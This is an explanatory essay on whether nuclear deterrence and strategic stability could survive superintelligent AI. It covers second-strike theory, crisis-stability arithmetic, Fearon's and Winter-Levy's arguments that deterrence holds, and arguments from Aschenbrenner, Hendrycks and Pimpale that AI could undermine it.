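# Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability if AI Becomes Superintelligent

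## How nuclear deterrence works, and what an unknown unknown is

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. Governments with nuclear weapons expect that nobody will launch a nuclear attack on them, because the attacker's own country would be ruined in return. They do not expect to be able to stop a determined attack. American and European strategists worked out most of the theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, for bombers, missiles and submarines whose performance they could estimate. Researchers now ask whether the theory would still hold if some country built AI far more capable than any person, since nobody can say in advance what such a system might invent.

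### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A government can deter an attack by making it likely to fail (denial) or by making even a successful attack ruinous for the attacker (punishment). In Nakao's (2019) *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, denial raises the chance of defeating the aggressor's forces, while punishment raises the aggressor's losses by damaging what its civilians value. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* gives a non-nuclear example, in which a state signals denial by being able to send reinforcements quickly and punishment by stationing extra strike forces nearby. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment because denial works poorly against nuclear weapons, since a defence that stops nine in ten warheads still loses cities.

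Strategists saw early that a threat of punishment is empty if a first strike can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. In Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, a collection of essays for the US Army War College, Michael Gerson discusses two American books from 1946. Bernard Brodie argued in one that the atomic bomb was chiefly a threat to cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind would avert war. In the other, William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases", in which the side that struck first would destroy the other's bombs before it could use them.

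Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, turned this worry into a calculation. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter spread the ten bombers over ten sites and gave them shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater. Each still had about one chance in a million of surviving. He concluded that deterrence depends on the ability to carry out a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. He listed six requirements for this. The forces must be safe and affordable to run in peacetime; they must survive the attack; leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order out; and the weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy their targets despite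 shelters and evacuation.

The nuclear powers use redundancy to protect their ability to retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe how the United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Lalwani names three ways to prevent a rival's second strike. The first is a disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", which destroys or disables all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The second is to disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The third is a missile defence good enough to stop whatever weapons are left.

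### The arithmetic of an attack

Suppose that a country's leaders are considering a nuclear attack. Compared with staying at peace, they would gain G if no retaliation followed and lose L if it did. They believe that retaliation would follow with probability r. On average, the attack is worth

(1 − r)G − rL

to them, and this is greater than zero only if

r < G / (G + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the right-hand side is 1/100. The attack is then worthwhile only if the leaders put the chance of retaliation below 1 percent, so they would have to be more than 99 percent sure that they could prevent it by destroying, silencing or intercepting the other side's forces. If the loss would be 999 times the gain, they would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure. This is why a few surviving submarines can deter a much stronger country. The value of r is the attackers' own estimate, which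 may have little to do with the true state of anyone's arsenal.

The formula assumes that peace is safe, but in a crisis it may not be. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) compared striking with waiting when there is some probability q that the other side will strike first. He defined the "critical risk" as the value of q at which leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

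For illustration, suppose peace is worth 0, G is 1, L is 99, and being struck first is worth −100. Attacking is then worth 1 − 100r and waiting is worth −100q, so the leaders prefer to attack once q rises above r − 0.01. If they think retaliation is only 10 percent likely, they hold back on a calm day, because 10 percent is far above the 1 percent threshold. But they would attack if they saw more than a 9 percent chance that the enemy was about to strike. If they thought retaliation was 90 percent likely, they would hold back until that chance passed 89 percent. A force that barely meets the 1 percent threshold would therefore deter an attack on a calm day but not in a crisis.

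Ellsberg advised raising the other side's critical risk by making one's own weapons hard to destroy without making them much better at striking first. Submarines fit that description, but unprotected, slow-firing missiles in Europe did not. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of the missiles, so they added little to retaliation. But they would have been quite useful in an American first strike, and would have given Soviet leaders one more reason to shoot early.

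### Credibility and signals

The value of r depends on the will to retaliate as well as on surviving weapons. A threat is credible if its targets believe that its makers would carry it out. They have an obvious reason for doubt, because retaliation saves nobody at home once the bombs have fallen. Winter-Levy describes the resulting contests as a "balance of nerves" more than a balance of power. By his figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are limits to what Washington can force on Moscow. On matters the Russians care about enough, they can always do something that raises the risk of nuclear escalation or an accident.

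Leaders try to influence such beliefs by signalling, which means taking actions or making statements meant to change what a rival believes about their abilities or intentions. But a rival may read the same action in more than one way. James Acton recounts in Colby and Gerson that in August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft, which made them harder to destroy on the ground. Acton points out that such steps can also look like preparations to escalate, whether or not anyone intends them to.

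### The security dilemma and strategic stability

This problem is an instance of the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the Germans knew that the same fleet could seize their colonies and cut off their trade at any time. When Germany built a large navy of its own, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis says they were right, but that they overlooked how their own ships looked to the Germans.

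Jervis adds that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. When power is shifting, this becomes a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength. Its rival may then consider a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the rising state to be stronger later.

Nuclear strategists concluded from this that each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls senators asking Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces the United States could not destroy. McNamara replied that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to attack. Schelling also says that he and his colleagues took the word "stable" from elementary physics,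 where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance.

Governments use the phrase "strategic stability" loosely, but in the narrow sense it has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, and arms race stability is the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Acton argues that both kinds of instability come from the fear that an enemy might strike first in a crisis, which can push a state to use its weapons within minutes or to build more over years. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. In Acton's account, Khrushchev's alarm helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba to make the Soviet Union less vulnerable, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

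### What the theory takes for granted

Ellsberg was careful to say that deterrence can fail even when the sums favour peace. The estimates may be wrong, or the facts behind them may change within the period that matters. The other side may also act on impulse, in confusion, or through subordinates without authority. Put more fully, the classical theory depends on five conditions:

- Decisions about nuclear war belong to people whom a rival can identify, and those people value their own survival and their country's.
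- Enough weapons would survive a first strike, with working communications, to do damage that the attacker could not accept.
- Each side understands what the other is threatening, and what would set it off.
- The victim of an attack can tell who made it, since retaliation needs an address.
- New threats to the arsenals appear slowly enough for their owners to answer them.

People rarely mention the last condition, perhaps because it held without anyone's effort. Schelling estimates that American officials took 12 years from 1945 to grasp that their retaliatory force might not survive a surprise attack. For much of that time the mistake carried little risk, because the United States had far more weapons. Gerson counts 428 American atomic weapons in 1951 and 25 Soviet ones. Fixing the weakness took more years. The Air Force kept some bombers in the air, and the government replaced Atlas and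 Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, with solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. There would have been no time for these changes if the weakness had come and gone within months.

### Measurable risks, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Strategists have always worked with uncertainty, but different kinds of uncertainty need different treatment. Wohlstetter's essay contains an example of each kind.

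Some risks can be calculated from existing data, such as flight records. In 1956 American bombers flew an average of 31 of the about 732 hours in a month. If a surprise attack had come at a random moment, roughly 4 percent of them would have been in the air, some without bombs or a full load of fuel.

A known unknown is a question one knows to ask but cannot answer. For American planners in the late 1950s, the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles were known unknowns. Planners could estimate a range for each and prepare for the worst case. Wohlstetter warned them not to take comfort from their ignorance, as some military commentators had. Soviet leaders knew how many missiles they had, so American doubts about the number would not deter them.

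An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought to list or given a specific probability. Wohlstetter's example is Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had done military analysis during the war. In a 1956 book, Blackett granted that the armed forces might be hiding some invention that changed everything, but judged it "fairly safe to disregard this possibility." A few pages later, he doubted a claim that the Americans could make hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile. The claim was true, and it invalidated his calculations.

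Blackett's mistake is only partly an example of an unknown unknown. Once he had heard of the small warhead, it was a possibility he knew about but considered too unlikely. The unknown unknowns were all the other possibilities he had dismissed as secret inventions. A pure example can be identified only in hindsight, because a possibility is no longer an unknown unknown once it has been named. Blackett's mistake also shows that whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge we mean, since one side may already have a finished design for something the other has never imagined.

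### Where superintelligence comes in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence goes well beyond that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks." Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field. The essay adds that nobody may notice when a system first reaches that level. In 1949 American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test, but the essay predicts no equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence.

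Superintelligence matters to deterrence because it could do weapons research, and much else, faster and better than people can. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation." They fear that it could lead to a strategic monopoly, in which one state's advantage cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leaves them at its mercy. They list several routes to that position, such as ways of finding submarines. The list ends with superweapons that they say are beyond present foresight, "unknown unknowns" that could undermine strategic stability.

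The passage has only that one sentence on the subject, with no estimate of how likely such weapons are and no account of how leaders should reason about them. Still, they are hard to rule out. Engineers can test a claim about submarine detection against the physics of seawater, and navies can look for countermeasures, but neither can do this for a weapon no one has described. The history of nuclear weapons is also a reason for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine." The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the nuclear chain reaction.

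### The nuclear setting in late 2026

Any such surprise would now come at a time when nuclear powers have few agreed limits on their weapons. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, wrote that the two countries had no bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades. They mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which ended in August. According to Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had rejected a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and his administration wanted a new kind of arms control that included China.

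The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally held every five years, ended in May without agreement on a final document. In an overview, Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers" and doubts that anyone can adapt an approach built for two superpowers to three. The security dilemma suggests one reason, because if one country builds a force large enough to deter two rivals together, each rival may fear that the force is large enough to disarm it. The overview also lists a French plan, disclosed in March, to enlarge France's arsenal, a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July, and Golden Dome, the expansion of American air and missile defences that Trump announced in January 2025. From the Russian or Chinese point of view, a working shield would make their retaliation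 less likely to get through, whatever its builders intended.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked for 80 minutes, partly about nuclear weapons. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a 2022 statement by their governments, Britain and France, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. A Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), noted that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Kimball points out that the five powers have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. As of December, the United States was not negotiating nuclear limits with Russia or China.

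## The view that nuclear deterrence will hold

Some strategists expect nuclear deterrence to survive even superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, and he doubts that it would let any country conquer a nuclear-armed one. If he is right, a nuclear power that came second in the AI race would not be at the winner's mercy, and countries would have much less reason to race or to attack a rival's AI projects.

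### Auctions instead of wrestling matches

Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics more by letting a country attack an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than by the size of the explosion. In earlier wars, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population, economy and allies. But a nuclear power that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities.

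In Fearon's terms, this turns a serious crisis from a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about winning, into an auction. Each government can bid by raising the chance of nuclear war, or by using a few weapons, until one decides that the issue is not worth a higher bid. How much each side cares then matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

The side with more at stake in a crisis will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government gains v if it prevails, gets 0 if it backs down, and loses L if the crisis ends in nuclear war. It should hold out only while the chance of war is below v / (v + L), a threshold that does not depend on the size of either side's army. If L is 100 for both sides, a ruler who values staying in power at 50 will accept a risk of up to about 33 percent, while a distant great power that values removing him at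 1 will accept about 1 percent.

Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon thinks it can now deter an invasion by itself. He adds that having thousands more warheads than North Korea has not helped the United States stop Kim Jong Un's weapons programme. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at about 1,000 to 1. If AI made both of them ten times richer, the ratio would be 10,000 to 1, but it is hard to see how that would help them.

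North Korea is an imperfect test of nuclear deterrence, because nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. China was its ally, and Seoul is so close to the border that, as Fearon mentions in a footnote, it is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. But the case shows that a country with a huge economic lead can't always make others obey.

AI might also give one side an advantage in a contest of nuclear threats without ending the contest. Winter-Levy describes an old dispute over the value of destroying most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. The main academic view is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", arguing that losing two cities is very different from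 losing 20. American threats to escalate also become more credible if a rival believes that Washington can limit the damage.

In the example above, a defence that cut the great power's loss from 100 to 10 would raise the risk it would accept from 1 percent to 9 percent. To match the ruler's 33 percent, the defence would have to cut the loss to 2. When one side cares that much more about the outcome, only a nearly perfect defence would reverse the result. A modest improvement in defence could be enough if both sides valued what was at stake equally.

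### What no intelligence could do

Fearon argues that a country could escape this situation only if AI gave it either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He objects to debating an AI that can do anything anyone imagines, so he asks what even a superintelligence could not do. He admits that the limits he identifies are loose, and some are much firmer than others.

The laws of physics are the firmest limit on a superintelligent AI, but they rule out little that matters for deterrence. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that any AI would still need energy and that its engines would still waste some of it as heat. Fearon gives the example that AI will not invent faster-than-light travel, but nobody's plan for disarming a nuclear power depends on that. A new weapon can also transform warfare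 without breaking the laws of physics, as the atomic bomb did. Fearon doubts that physics and engineering allow a perfect missile shield, but he isn't sure.

Private randomisation also firmly limits what an AI can predict, but only in some cases. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in a closed room, no AI can know the result in advance, because it lacks the measurements it would need. As Fearon notes, this is certain only until the order goes out. The protection also depends on how many options there are and how many the enemy can hit. If a missile crew picks one of 100 hiding places at random, an enemy that can hit ten of them will miss the crew nine times in ten. Randomising doesn't protect the crew from an enemy that can hit all 100 places or watch the road.

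Fearon's next limit is complexity combined with missing information. He says no AI could tell us whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post on LessWrong, traces this kind of limit to physics. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until no forecast is reliable, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from removing them all. A commenter on the post objected that little follows from this about what an AI could do. People have reached the Moon and survived in Antarctica by learning the regularities in their surroundings, which chaos does not prevent. An attacker also needs the current locations of submarines rather than a forecast of events years away.

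The limit is more convincing when Fearon applies it to the attacker's confidence. In a disarming strike, thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation or learn the odds from past cases. An AI could supply a probability, but its owners would struggle to tell whether it was reliable. (Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that no computer could solve some of the problems involved.) Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about retaliation, so these doubts would protect the victim even if the strike would have worked. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply accept an AI's claim to know, with 100 percent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

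A cautious president would not trust an AI system's untested prediction that a first strike would succeed. But a navy can test its sensors on its own submarines, even though it cannot rehearse a nuclear war. Leaders who had seen the system be right about everything else might believe this prediction too.

Fearon's last limit is the difficulty of coordinating people. Even if an AI designs a brilliant drone swarm, somebody still has to build the factories and an army has to learn to use the weapon, which involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon compares this limit to the impossibility of faster-than-light travel. He cites Arrow's theorem, a proof that no voting rule can combine people's preferences while meeting a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. But armies and companies run largely on orders, so the theorem restricts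 them less than it restricts electorates. AI workers might not have conflicting preferences at all, and Fearon cites a warning that a leader could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. The difficulty of coordination is a reason to expect delay, but Fearon does not show how long the delay would be.

### Adaptation and political control

Lalwani and Winter-Levy rely more on the threatened country seeing the danger and responding. They argue that its AI would not need to be as good as its rival's, because a cheap decoy can waste an expensive weapon. The attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying all of the country's nuclear weapons, so the country only has to keep it unsure.

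Fearon notes that American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel underneath any missile shield. He expects that if a shield ever became perfect, rivals would try to smuggle small bombs into the United States, as traffickers do with drugs. Smuggling was already an option in 1950, when the Soviet Union could have hit the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by hiding bombs on merchant ships bound for American harbours.

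Adaptation can be slow, however. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that from the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet navy was late to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. The American navy became better at tracking them than most people realise, though never good enough for a disarming strike. He and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open windows of vulnerability, and they regard this as the main uncertainty in their argument.

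They also doubt that technical superiority brings political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it lost both wars after years of fighting. These cases are good evidence that a superpower can fail to govern people who resist it, but weaker evidence about blackmail. A country that could destroy its rival without fear of retaliation might demand only that the rival disarm, without trying to govern it.

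### American restraint from 1945 to 1949

Winter-Levy also argues that leaders who have an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*), and it did not attack the Soviet Union in that time. President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, according to an article in CrimeReads. Years later the Army Secretary, Kenneth Royall, was still asking who could authorise the use of the bomb and in what circumstances. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper that aimed to reduce Soviet power "by methods short of war".

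In Winter-Levy's account, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. Some people did favour preventive war, and the historian Gian Gentile describes the idea as widespread among those planning for the atomic age. But it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who supported it were often cryptic about it.

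The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union compliant either. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react. Stalin began the blockade of West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly has weaknesses as a precedent for the AI era. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so the United States was choosing whether to start a preventive war, and for most of the period it had few bombs with which to fight one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* notes that the monopoly ended far sooner than Washington had thought possible, and leaders who expect to stay ahead for years are under little pressure to act.

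The months after the Soviet test are better evidence. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union could launch a heavy surprise atomic attack. It considered war as one of four possible courses but recommended a rapid build-up instead. The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs by that June. Its leaders knew that their advantage was shrinking and still did not attack, which is encouraging, although it is only a single decision by one government.

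### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib make an argument that is meant to work whether or not AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal, which they do not claim to know. They argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone is in danger if it fails, whoever wins.

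In the formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the damage expected from retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. For the AGI race, however, the model assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely and that the loser cannot strike back, so waiting does not make anyone safer. Fearon disputes the assumption behind this result. If the loser's nuclear weapons still work, a winner that attempts conquest still risks retaliation.

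Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race might gain a great deal, because nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, so the American government could not credibly threaten to risk its own cities over it. The side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win such proxy wars, so a country with a large lead in AI might start more of them without much increasing the risk of all-out nuclear war. If China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

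Strategists use the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that when both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Nuclear powers sometimes fight each other directly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the short conflict of May 2025, in which India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

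Fearon is less sure that AI would help the aggressor in conventional wars. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would make them easier to hit. If both sides could hack each other's systems, commanders might also lose confidence in any complicated operation. But he accepts that the first country to use such AI well could seize "marginal territory", and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This kind of deterrence protects nuclear powers from conquest but does much less for those without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan, and some of them might decide to build their own.

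The other half of the argument assumes that AGI can defeat nuclear deterrence. The one country able to do so could then demand tribute or annex territory. Goldstein and Salib expect its rivals to take desperate measures first. They might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a code to stop them. A weak country might threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that once disarming strikes looked more feasible, every nuclear power would have to assume that its weapons were at greater risk.

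This half is less secure. Many of the dangers arise while deterrence still holds, and a government that expected to get through that period quickly might think the gain worth the risk. AI might also make retaliation less likely without ruling it out, in which case deterrence could hold in calm times but fail in a crisis.

### What the position concedes

None of these writers expects a comfortable world, because adapting to preserve deterrence would itself be an arms race. Winter-Levy says it would be expensive and increase hostility between the countries involved. It would also cause more accidents. Crews who drive missile trucks faster to avoid detection will crash more often. Governments that cut back radio traffic or let junior officers launch weapons would make their arsenals harder to disable, but would also make an accidental launch more likely.

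*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and that war is more likely to start from mutual fear in a crisis. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which takes time and adds to the arms race.

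Fearon worries more about AI that helps individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. He writes that if anyone could design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Governments have to consider retaliation and the health of their own populations, but a small group may have no territory to retaliate against. Fearon hopes that the United States and China will cooperate on this, as Washington and Moscow did against the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects this to be harder because the same research has enormous medical value and inspectors would struggle to tell medical work from weapons work. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, so his argument covers only AI that people control.

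## The view that superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence

Fearon asks whether AI could give a country a disarming strike or a nearly perfect missile shield. People who expect nuclear deterrence to fail think this question is too narrow, because a superintelligence would speed up all weapons research. Its owners could pursue both at once, along with methods that nobody has imagined. A rival might design a counter to every new weapon and still lose its deterrent, because each new weapon would arrive before the rival had finished building its counter to the last one.

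If a country has a 90 percent chance of countering any one threat to its arsenal in time, its chance of countering 20 in a row is only 12 percent. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a sensor that exposed every submarine would still leave the country its missiles on trucks. If submarines, trucks and silos were each vulnerable a tenth of the time, independently of one another, all three would be vulnerable together only a thousandth of the time. However, an attacker with a superintelligence could try to make those periods coincide, so they might not be independent.

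### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary for an online reading group, defines it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain such a lead. Leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is rarely enough for domination. But the same lead in time gives a much larger advantage when progress is fast. A project six months ahead would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

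The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest note to the same summary. New technologies usually spread, because their inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The objection is weaker when a country is in the lead. A country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined, and it could forbid its companies to sell the technology to rivals.

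Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries with nuclear weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing a century of military research in less than ten years. He expects that a country with a lead of a year or two could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and mouse-sized drones would sneak up on the weapons and sabotage them. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also mentions new inventions, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons from a distance. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of that last idea. Nuclear weapons are not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that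 carry launch orders may be more exposed.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles.

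These examples show that better technology can win a conventional war easily, but not that it can stop the last few nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Losing one tank for every hundred destroyed is a crushing victory, but if the three or so Iranian missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

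Hendrycks and colleagues separate two things that Aschenbrenner mostly runs together. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A country with a strategic monopoly would have cancelled those deterrents too. For subnuclear dominance, their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Their list of inventions that might threaten nuclear deterrence itself is as follows:

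- a "transparent ocean", in which sensors reveal where submarines are
- AI that can pinpoint every mobile missile launcher
- a "fog of war machine", which produces elaborate deceptions to hide a country's intentions or abilities
- a missile defence that stops all retaliation
- the unknown unknowns

The items threaten deterrence to different degrees. A missile defence that stopped everything would end it, but a machine for deception might help the weaker side more, because that side's survival depends on hiding a few weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Commenters on Grace's summary had already argued about that comparison, because the Spaniards also relied on disease and many local allies. The Aztecs also had no way to destroy Spain.

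The boundary between the two kinds of advantage depends partly on how the victim responds. A cyberattack on a country's power grid is subnuclear only if its leaders decide not to answer with nuclear weapons. *superintelligence vs the second strike*, a post on LessWrong, describes how a leading country might exploit this uncertainty by demanding one small concession after another, none worth a nuclear war. But nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear response, since that may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. The writer suggests that the leading country would need AI good enough to predict or manipulate its rival's decisions, but expects the rival's own AI advisers to offer some protection.

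The same post gives a historical reason to think that speed matters. Intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs each threatened deterrence, but they arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both governments would have been tempted to strike first. The writer doubts that a disarming strike would work by itself, even with a large lead in AI, but thinks it might work if it destroyed most of a rival's weapons and a defence intercepted the rest. On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives a country time to develop its own AI, and a country that cannot do so eventually loses.

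The threat to deterrence depends partly on how quickly governments can change their forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that systems critical for strategic defence generally take very long to modify, so a country might be unable to keep up with weaknesses that a rival's AI had found. Attackers would be slow too because, as Fearon argues, armies still have to build and learn to use whatever an AI designs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview. But a secret weapon would still favour the attacker, who could prepare for years before the victim knew about it.

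### Pimpale's cost argument

Missile defence is the item on the list whose cost is easiest to estimate. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates it in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that no law of physics forbids disarming a nuclear power and that the obstacle has always been expense.

His example starts with a missile that costs 1 million dollars and an interceptor that costs 10 million. The defending country must then spend ten dollars on interceptors for every dollar its rival spends on missiles, so it loses the arms race. Suppose AI cuts the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars but a missile still costs the rival 1 million. The defending country then spends only ten cents to counter each dollar spent on missiles, and the rival cannot overcome the defence by building more of them.

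This works only if the rival's AI is much worse. If AI also made the rival's missiles a hundred times cheaper, the original cost ratio between missiles and interceptors would return, and if it made them only ten times cheaper, a missile and an interceptor would cost the same.

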